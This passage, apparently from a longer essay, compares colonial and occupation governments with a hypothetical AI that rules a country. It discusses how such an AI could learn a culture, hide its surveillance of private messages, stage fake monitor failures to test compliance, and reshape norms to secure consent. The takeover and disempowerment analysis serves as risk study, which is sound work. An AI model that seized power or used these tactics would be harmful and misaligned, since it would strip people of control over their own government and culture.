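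Iyer attributes the princes' better government to their incentives, though their knowledge of their people might also seem to explain it. A prince usually ruled for decades and could lose his throne if he governed badly enough, as happened in 21 of the 71 states she studied. A British officer who did badly normally moved to another district. Districts whose princes the British had deposed for misrule were no better off than those under direct rule, although those princes presumably knew their subjects about as well as other princes did.

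Iyer did not measure what anyone knew, so she can't rule out that knowledge mattered as well. In 1936 two-thirds of district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. An officer who leaves that soon has little reason to build a school, but he also has little time to find out where people want one.

Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, report that these differences had disappeared by 2001, which they attribute to government programmes to equalise services. That date may be too early, because the estimated gap in middle schools was still 8 points in 2001, almost as large as in 1991, though no longer statistically significant. By 2011 it was below 1 point. Other researchers have since found some advantages in the districts the British ruled, including more private investment and less land inequality, so the princes did not govern better in every respect.

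### The occupation of Japan

When the United States occupied Japan in 1945, few American officials knew the country well. Kingsberg Kadia (2019) writes that most Americans identified little with the Japanese and had a superior, paternalistic attitude toward them after the war. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, compared Japan to a twelve-year-old boy.

The government had tried to fill the gap in the spring of 1945, when the Office of War Information asked the anthropologist Ruth Benedict for a report on Japanese behaviour. She had never been to Japan and could not go during the war. She did her fieldwork among Japanese-Americans instead and wrote the report between May and August (Stille, 2003, *Experts Can Help Rebuild A Country*). She also used novels, films and other scholars' work. In 1946 she published an expanded version as *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword*, which describes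 a society held together by obligation, hierarchy and the fear of shame.

MacArthur kept Emperor Hirohito on the throne and did not try him for war crimes. Pen Online's *‘The Chrysanthemum and the Sword’, Understanding Japan from the United States* says he was following Ruth Benedict's advice, but the dates make it hard to give her much of the credit. Japan specialists in the State Department had argued for keeping the emperor well before she began her report on Japan. MacArthur warned Washington in January 1946 that prosecuting the emperor might require a million more troops, and Benedict's book came out later that year. In *Architects of Occupation*, the historian Dayna Barnes traces the policy to a wartime network of officials, think tanks, journalists and members of Congress. Benedict may have strengthened a view that many of them already held.

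Scholars also dispute how well Benedict understood Japan, as Uno and Lummis (2007) did in *Ruth Benedict’s Obituary for Japanese Culture*. Lummis objects that she mistook the ideology of one class, at an extraordinary moment, for the permanent culture of a whole people. Many of her central ideas came from interviews with one man, Robert Hashima, who passed on much of the official teaching of wartime Japan. Her 1943 report on Germany had treated Nazism as a recent doctrine that many Germans had not absorbed, but she made no such distinction for Japanese militarism. Even so, Japanese readers have bought more than 1.4 million copies of the book, according to *Ruth Benedict's Legacy of Shame*, and it became a starting point for Japanese writing about what makes Japan distinctive. Her description affected how Japanese people saw themselves, as outsiders' descriptions of caste did in India.

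The occupation owed far more to Japanese officials than to Benedict. MacArthur's headquarters mostly issued directives to the existing government, whose ministries, police and tax offices carried them out. The Americans barred about 200,000 people from public life, but most of these were military officers, and the civil service survived largely intact. The agriculture ministry itself drafted the first version of the land reform, which transferred roughly a third of Japan's farmland. The Americans insisted on a stronger version, but local committees decided which fields to transfer, so the Americans didn't need to know who farmed what in a particular village.

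The constitution drew on knowledge of Japan, even though MacArthur's staff drafted it in about a week in February 1946. Japanese officials revised the text before parliament passed it, and the country had had parliaments and political parties for decades. Beate Sirota, the 22-year-old American who drafted the clause on equality in marriage, had grown up in Tokyo and was one of the few drafters who knew from experience how Japanese wives lived. The constitution long outlasted the occupation, but it is not a clear case of foreign rulers succeeding without such knowledge.

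Japan's emperor had told his subjects in a radio broadcast to accept defeat, and the American occupiers met almost no violent resistance. People were exhausted by the war, and many blamed their own military leaders for it. They could also expect the occupation to end, as it officially did in 1952. The Americans ruled through Japan's own government, and people obey a temporary ruler in this way more easily than they accept a permanent foreign one.

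### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

The United States and its Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban in about two months in 2001. Over the next 20 years, Washington spent $145 billion rebuilding the country and another $837 billion on the war. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an independent American watchdog, reviewed the rebuilding effort in *What We Need to Learn*. The review drew on more than 760 interviews and came out in August 2021, the month the Taliban retook Kabul.

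The review found that American officials rarely had even a mediocre understanding of the society they were trying to change. Some mistakes were about basic facts, such as requiring wheelchair ramps at new schools in places a wheelchair could not reach. Others were about power. Officials gave warlords government posts, expecting this to tame them, but the warlords used the posts to enrich their followers. Security contractors used American money to pay insurgents not to attack American convoys, which helped fund the insurgency.

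The courts are the clearest example. Between 2003 and 2015 the United States spent more than $1 billion on the rule of law in Afghanistan, about 90 per cent of it on a formal legal system. Afghans settled an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of civil disputes informally, in their own communities. After American and Afghan troops cleared the Taliban from Marjah in 2010, the official judges there heard five cases in a year. The Taliban settled disputes faster, under rules people already understood. SIGAR concluded that this gave the Taliban at least a little legitimacy among some Afghans.

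But ignorance does not fully explain even this failure. By 2009 the State Department acknowledged that informal justice was important, yet informal justice still received only a fraction of the money. Barnett Rubin, a former adviser to the department, said that competing with the Taliban's courts would have meant allowing sharia, which was politically impossible. In other cases officials did not look for information because they wanted to replace Afghan institutions and saw no need to understand them. The review calls this a "willful disregard" for what they could have learned.

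The Americans might not have learned enough anyway. An adviser to General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander, said a successful campaign required "a level of local knowledge that I don't have about my own hometown". Officials who depended on Afghan partners for information were easy to deceive, and one said Afghans had "played" his team all the time. Staff also took what they had learned with them when they went home. Sopko (2020), the inspector general, told Congress that most military, embassy and civilian staff left after a year or less.

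Only one of the review's seven lessons is about failure to understand the context. The others concern incoherent strategy, unrealistic deadlines, projects Afghans could not maintain, unsuitable staff, violence, and a failure to check what worked. Some of these problems would have defeated a well-informed government too. For example, a judge who knows local custom well still can't hold hearings in a district where insurgents will kill him.

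Two other explanations do not rest on ignorance of Afghan culture. One is that the Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan throughout the war. The other comes from Carter Malkasian, a historian who spoke Pashto and had worked as an American official in Helmand. He argues that the Taliban could win acceptance by presenting themselves as defenders of Islam against foreign occupation, which the government could not do because it depended on the occupiers.

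Ashraf Ghani's career also counts against ignorance as the main cause. Ghani, president of Afghanistan from 2014, was born there, had a doctorate in anthropology and had co-written the book *Fixing Failed States*. Critics complained that he listened to too few people, but he surely knew the culture far better than any American commander. He still fled the country in August 2021 as his army collapsed.

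### Comparing the cases

| Case | Knowledge of the culture | Local helpers | Taking power | Keeping power | Administering | Governing with consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-eastern Nigeria | Little about village government before 1930 | Chiefs whom the British had appointed | Yes, by force | Yes, until 1960 | Badly, through corrupt courts | Very little |
| India | A great deal, partly distorted | Clerks, soldiers, landlords and princes | Yes, over about a century | Yes, until 1947, after a serious revolt in 1857 | Order and revenue, yes; schools and clinics, poorly | From some elites more than from most people |
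| Japan | Some, mostly second-hand | An experienced civil service and the emperor | Yes, after winning the war | Yes, until the Americans left in 1952 | Well | Mostly, though people were obeying their own government |
| Afghanistan | Little about local politics, and soon lost | Warlords and new ministries | Yes, with Afghan allies | No; the allied government fell in 2021 | Gains in health and schooling, but heavy dependence on aid | Little, especially in contested areas |

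In these cases, the quality of the local helpers predicts success better than the foreign rulers' knowledge of the culture. The Americans probably understood Japanese villages no better than the British understood Igbo ones, yet they achieved far more. Japan had a working government that people were used to obeying, and the Americans kept it. In south-eastern Nigeria and Afghanistan, the foreigners put people they had chosen themselves in charge. Keeping existing officials takes much less cultural knowledge than choosing good new ones.

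Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are not a fair sample. All of them involve Britain or the United States in the last three centuries. The Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century, learned Chinese, kept the Confucian examinations for officials and ruled until 1912. Including the Manchus would make cultural knowledge look more useful. The sample also leaves out invaders who lost before they could govern anyone, some of whom may have lost because they misjudged the people they attacked. A similar selection problem weakens Scott's collection of failed schemes.

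It is also hard to isolate the effect of ignorance because every ruler in the table had both soldiers and local help. A government with enough soldiers can survive mistakes that would bring down a weaker one, so its survival doesn't show that the mistakes were harmless. The cases show that the people at the top could hold power for a long time while ignorant of much of the culture. Because they all had local help, the cases can't show what would happen to a government in which nobody knew the culture.

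Comparisons within one country are more informative, because fewer other things differ. Indirect rule caused less trouble in northern Nigeria, where the British ruled through emirs who already governed, than in the south-east, where they created chiefs. Iyer's study is better still, because chance played a large part in whether foreign officials or princes governed an area. But the officials and princes differed in how long they served and what they stood to lose, as well as in what they knew.

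### How an AI would differ from a foreign ruler

A language model may have read much of what a country has published, whereas Benedict had a few months, limited materials and a handful of informants. That reading would have helped in Japan, where people wrote a great deal, but much less at Oloko, because few Igbo women could write in 1929 and most of the surviving documents about them came from officials. A model trained on colonial records might treat the warrant chiefs as legitimate rulers. The Company's judges had a similar problem with Sanskrit texts, which recorded what learned men thought the law should be.

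An AI could also pay attention to everyone at once. A thousand officers could not listen to 200 million people, and those who learned something about a district soon moved away. An AI with a copy in every village would have noticed the petitions of 1928, and it could have compared what thousands of Afghans said about a warlord before giving him a ministry. But close attention can cause offence. The Women's War began because a man came to count a woman's household, and an AI that watched every household would be collecting such information continuously.

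The greatest difference may be that an AI has neither a human body nor relatives. Even a British officer who had never studied Igbo custom knew what it was to be hungry, to bury a parent and to fear soldiers, so he could guess at some of what a villager felt. An AI would know these things only from people's descriptions, though it would have a great many of them. Foreign rulers could also partly join the society they ruled. Company officials in eighteenth-century India often had Indian wives or companions, whose families could advise them, ask favours and complain. An AI would have no relatives to advise it, and a woman in Nwanyeruwa's position could not shame it by asking whether its mother had been counted.

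## Whether a ruler can learn a culture while governing it

The British learned something about how Igbo villages governed themselves only after a revolt, and they abolished the warrant chiefs in 1930. An AI that seized a country without knowing its customs might learn much faster. If it could, a ruler would not have to know a culture before governing it, even if every ruler needs the knowledge eventually.

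### Learning in office

Besides paying attention to everyone at once, an AI could run trials, for example by collecting the household tax after the harvest in thirty villages and at midwinter in thirty others. If a rule worked badly, the AI could change it everywhere on the same day. It also would not have to govern much at first. It could keep the existing officials, as the Americans did in Japan, and watch how they applied the old laws before writing its own.

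Whether an AI could learn a culture while governing it depends on how much lasting harm its mistakes do. Suppose the AI sends a tax demand to every household in mourning. If it discovers its mistake within a week, it can apologise and return the money, and some people may think better of it for doing so. But a family that sold its only cow to pay may be unable to buy her back, and the AI can't revive anyone killed in a riot over the demand. People's expectations of one another are also hard to restore. Households that have seen their neighbours refuse to pay know that refusal is possible, and if the AI withdraws the demand, they may conclude that refusing works.

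Trials would catch many mistakes while they were still small, but they would often miss rare disasters. Suppose a new tax rule would start a revolt in one village out of 200. A trial in thirty villages would have an 86 per cent chance of producing no revolt. If the AI then applied the rule to 10,000 villages, it could expect about 50 revolts, and more if they spread.

China's government took a long time to decide that its zero-covid policy was a mistake, but then corrected it quickly. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. Protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. According to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the movement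 had been growing for months despite heavy online censorship and surveillance. The authorities then detained some protesters, which probably made other people less willing to complain about the next mistake.

### A model of learning and drift

A ruler also has to keep up with changes in the culture. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that each month a ruler learns a share *l* of the norms it does not know, while a share *d* of the norms it does know change. If it knows a share *K* of the norms this month, then next month it will know

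*K* + *l*(1 − *K*) − *dK*.

Its knowledge stops growing when the gains equal the losses, so that *l*(1 − *K*) = *dK*. This gives *K* = *l*/(*l* + *d*).

If *l* is 0.30 and *d* is 0.02, the ruler ends up knowing about 94 per cent of the norms. If people hide their views and *l* falls to 0.05, the figure drops to about 71 per cent. The last column of the table describes an AI that learned the culture before it took power, perhaps while working as an assistant, when people spoke freely to it. They grew careful once it ruled them.

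| Months in power | Starts ignorant; people speak freely | Starts ignorant; people hide their views | Learned beforehand; people then hide their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| 6 | 84% | 25% | 86% |
| 12 | 93% | 42% | 81% |
| 24 | 94% | 59% | 75% |
| Long run | 94% | 71% | 71% |

What the ruler knew on its first day makes no difference in the long run, because the formula contains only the two rates. But if people hide their views, the AI that learned the culture beforehand still knows nearly twice as much after a year as the one that started ignorant, and a new ruler may be easiest to overthrow in its first year. If people speak freely, studying beforehand saves only a few months. So the best argument for learning a culture first may be that people will tell an assistant things they would not tell a ruler.

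The model's most important omission is that some norms matter far more than others. A ruler that knew 94 norms out of 100 might know only minor ones, such as how to greet an elder or when people should remove their shoes, and not know that it must leave mourners alone. Serious norms may be easier to learn than the average norm, since people react strongly when someone breaks them. But some rarely come up, such as what a government owes the families after a mine collapses, and others concern subjects that people avoid discussing.

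The model also treats norms as separate facts, though a ruler that understood one custom could often guess at related ones. It leaves out whether the ruler notices when a norm has changed. A ruler that doesn't notice may give offence because it sees no reason to ask.

### Why power spoils the evidence

The fall in *l* from 0.30 to 0.05 is invented, but there are good reasons to expect people to become less informative when an AI takes power. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called it preference falsification when people misstate what they want because of social pressure. The pressure can come from neighbours as well as the police. Villagers may all praise the household tax in public because each thinks the others support it.

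Kuran had earlier used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In a 1991 article, he imagines a society of ten people, each of whom will openly oppose the government once a certain percentage of the society does so. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because one protester is only 10 per cent of the society and the next-lowest threshold is 20.

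Now suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a bad week, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins the protest, bringing it to 20 per cent. That is enough for the next person to join, which brings it to 30 per cent, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Just before she joined, an observer would have seen one dissident and nine apparently loyal citizens, the same as the week before.

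An AI new to power might also overestimate its support. After a revolution, people who were content under the old government have a reason to say they always hated it. An AI that replaced an unpopular government might hear a lot of praise from people who were waiting to see how it treated its critics.

Farrell explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) that authoritarian governments sometimes run opinion polls that only officials can see, or set up petition systems, because they want to know about discontent without letting discontented people discover how many others there are. *AI as Governance* (Farrell 2025) argues that AI does not remove the difficulty of learning what citizens think, because citizens who censor themselves keep the information such a government most wants out of its data.

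Farrell's main evidence is Eddie Yang's study of Chinese censorship, which used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media service. According to Farrell, the foreign material that made the AI censor more accurate came from Chinese speakers on Twitter, whose posts included the kinds of remarks that people no longer made on Weibo.

A reader of Farrell's post compared this to an old joke in which the Soviets conquer the world but keep Finland capitalist so that they will know what goods cost. An AI that ruled only one country could learn from emigrants and foreigners, although they would not talk quite as its own subjects would if they were free. If it ruled the whole world, there would be no emigrants or foreigners to learn from. It might promise one province complete freedom of speech, but the people there would have to believe the promise before they said anything useful.

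Another reader objected that the Chinese government has held power since 1949 without needing especially good data on public opinion. It has had a loyal elite, close ties to the army, and informants who report what their neighbours say. A government can keep power for decades on poor information, but it can still build clinics in the wrong places, and it can't easily tell whether people would obey if it stopped watching them.

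Even people who are not afraid may change their behaviour to suit a measurement. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Suppose the AI treats a low number of complaints as evidence that a district accepts the tax, and sends inspectors wherever complaints rise. People will soon learn that complaining brings inspectors and will stop complaining, which the AI will mistake for acceptance.

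Anastasopoulos and Lian add that officials hide incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate them when their superiors want vigilance. An AI that governed without human officials would avoid this problem, but it would still depend on what citizens chose to reveal. A reputation for seeing everything might make this worse, since people who believe they are always watched have more reason to pretend. Propaganda can also mislead a ruler. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, describes how governments pay for bots and commenters to repeat their views online, where AI systems may later learn from them. An AI that flooded the country with praise for its own tax would have to avoid mistaking that praise for public opinion.

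### Watching what people do

An AI could give more weight to what people did than to what they said. Anyone can say that the tax is fair, but paying it when nobody is checking costs money. The AI could announce that its payment monitors had failed in some districts and see whether households there still paid. This would test voluntary compliance fairly well, at least until people began to suspect that the failures were tests.

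Behaviour often doesn't reveal people's reasons. If women stop going to a clinic, the cause might be the fee, the male doctor or a rumour about the vaccines, and each calls for a different response. The AI could change one thing at a time and watch attendance, but it can only test explanations it has thought of.

Private messages would help the AI learn people's reasons, because people tell their friends why they are angry, although they also tell them what they think they want to hear. If the AI visited a household the day after someone there complained in a message, people would work out that it was reading their messages and stop complaining in them. It might keep the secret by acting only on patterns across thousands of messages. It could then improve the clinic without revealing how it had learned of the problem, but it would have to resist using the same information against an organiser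 of a tax strike.

### Asking simulated people

A ruler could instead question simulated subjects, who have nothing to fear. Researchers already do something like this when they tell a language model to answer a survey as, say, a retired farmer with conservative views. They call the result a synthetic respondent, or a digital twin if they build it from detailed information about a real person.

Some results are encouraging. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cite studies in which models playing people of a given gender, race, income and party reproduced such people's answers to surveys and experiments, capturing more than 80 per cent of the variance. In another study they describe, GPT-3 accurately predicted Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes and arguments about covid vaccine mandates, although its training data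 came from before the pandemic. So a simulation can sometimes predict how people will respond to a situation that is new to them, as life under an AI would be.

Simulations of individuals have done much worse. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers built digital twins from people's answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. The average correlation was 0.20, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than a language model given no information about the individuals.

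No twin could match a person perfectly, because people are not perfectly consistent. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) mentions research that judges twins against how consistently people answer the same survey two weeks apart. It also reports that in industry tests the models became less accurate as the target group became narrower, which is a bad sign for a ruler who wants to know about one valley.

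*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives a clearer idea of what goes wrong. The researchers built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the 28-country European Social Survey, and compared each one's answers to 15 attitude questions with the participant's own. The synthetic respondents came closer to the typical answer for their profile than real people with that profile did, but hardly resembled the individuals they were based on.

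The simulated people's opinions also fitted together too neatly. If one trait, such as being on the left or the right, decided all of a person's answers, the answers would vary along one dimension. Real people's answers varied along nearly ten dimensions, and the simulated ones along about five. A devout simulated villager will tend to hold all the opinions expected of the devout, even though a real one may pray every day and still cheat on his taxes.

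A ruler may not need to know about individuals. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that models can predict broad cultural trends without reproducing the variety of people's opinions, since the trends average over it. This seems right for many purposes, such as estimating how much a tax will raise. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) and *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) both cite research in which the averages looked plausible but the variation between people, or the relationships between their answers, did not.

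In Kuran's example, the average threshold among the ten people is 47 before the woman's bad week and 46 after it. A simulation that estimated the average to within a point or two could not distinguish a society with one protester from one with nine. The AI could run the simulation thousands of times with slightly different thresholds and conclude that a revolt was possible. That would help a ruler, but the AI might have to conclude the same about every district.

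The larger difficulty is that simulated people have to be based on data about real people. The digital twins came from answers that people gave to researchers, whom they had little reason to fear. If the AI built its twins from what frightened subjects told it, the twins would repeat those subjects' evasions. It could use material from before it took power, but that would become less reliable as the culture changed.

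### Changing what it measures

An AI that governed a society would probably change its customs, whether it meant to or not, although this section has so far assumed that the ruler does not affect how fast customs change. Suppose the AI discovers that villagers accept the tax most readily on the day they have always met to mend the dykes, and moves collection to that day throughout the country. After a few years people may think of it as tax day and stay at home, which would leave the dykes unmended and make the day a poor one for collecting taxes.

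Guilbeault and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. As AI systems get better at describing a culture, they say, its future becomes harder to predict, because people use the same systems to influence it. In their example, a pollster discovers a new group of like-minded voters. Campaigns then write messages for that group, the messages change its members' opinions, and the pollster's description is soon out of date. They playfully call this an uncertainty principle, after Werner Heisenberg's rule that the more precisely one knows a particle's position, the less precisely one can know its momentum. They conclude that attempts to control cultural outcomes through AI "may be fundamentally limited".

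This is an analogy, and the evidence for it as a general rule is still indirect. Part of that evidence is that models lose accuracy when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. An AI that wrote most of what its subjects read, and then studied what they wrote in reply, might have a similar problem. But much of the unpredictability in the pollster example comes from rival campaigns pulling voters in different directions. A ruler without rivals would at least know its own plans, so it might predict the effects of its actions better than any campaign can now.

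As a rough estimate from the earlier model, if the AI's interventions raised *d* from 0.02 to 0.10, the share of norms it knew would settle at 75 per cent if people spoke freely and 33 per cent if they hid their views.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI might change a culture even if nobody planned it. AI systems already suggest phrases as people write, and they could come to produce most entertainment and teaching material. Many people might also have AI companions, therapists and advisers. Culture could then change much faster, since AI systems can produce and test new stories and slogans far more quickly than people can. Societies might no longer have the time they have usually had to learn to resist harmful ideas.

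They also expect AI systems to favour whatever is easy for AI systems to understand and pass on. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote so much about it that it entered the training data of later models, and a short prompt can now produce something like it in other companies' models. It did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

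### When people adapt to the ruler

If customs changed in this way, a ruler might need to learn less. People would gradually give up customs that the AI handled badly, as some Indians under British rule organised themselves to fit the census. A household that always had trouble getting its mourning exemption might stop asking for it. The AI would already know the manners of children who had learned them partly from AI tutors.

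The model can include this with one more term. Suppose that each month, in addition to what the AI learns, norms it has taught people replace a share *m* of the norms it does not know. The share it knows then settles at (*l* + *m*)/(*l* + *m* + *d*). If people hide their views, so that *l* is 0.05, and *d* is 0.02 and *m* is 0.15, the result is 91 per cent. The AI would know a larger share because it had replaced norms it did not know, without getting any better at finding out what people thought.

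Such an AI could meet every standard of effective rule set out earlier. It would keep power, collect taxes, provide services that people used, and perhaps govern with their consent. It might do this without knowing the original culture, if it survived long enough for the culture to change.

AI rule could still be a catastrophe even if people approved of it. They would be judging the AI by standards it had largely given them, so their approval would be weak evidence that their lives were going well. They might be lonely, or have fewer children than they would once have wanted, and not see this as a problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a culture that ruined its people used to tend to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. A culture that AI systems produced and passed on would not depend on people in that way. In the worst case they describe, people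 no longer understand the culture around them, and AI systems use them as a resource in conflicts over it.

They also describe a milder outcome, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these cultures have better tools than their ancestors had and produce remarkable work, but their cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Human culture as a whole might similarly flourish while people lost the ability to decide how it developed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this is not obviously bad in itself. But they worry that people could not change course if the culture began to harm them, and they count permanently losing that ability as a catastrophe even if most people live comfortably.

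Nobody chooses the culture they grow up in, and governments have always tried to shape it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, teachers in French village schools punished children for speaking Breton or Occitan, and most of those children's descendants now think of French as their own language. But the teachers were people too, and had to live in the society they were helping to make. Some of their pupils became teachers and ministers themselves, and could change what the schools taught. The children of an AI's subjects might never be in a position to make such changes.
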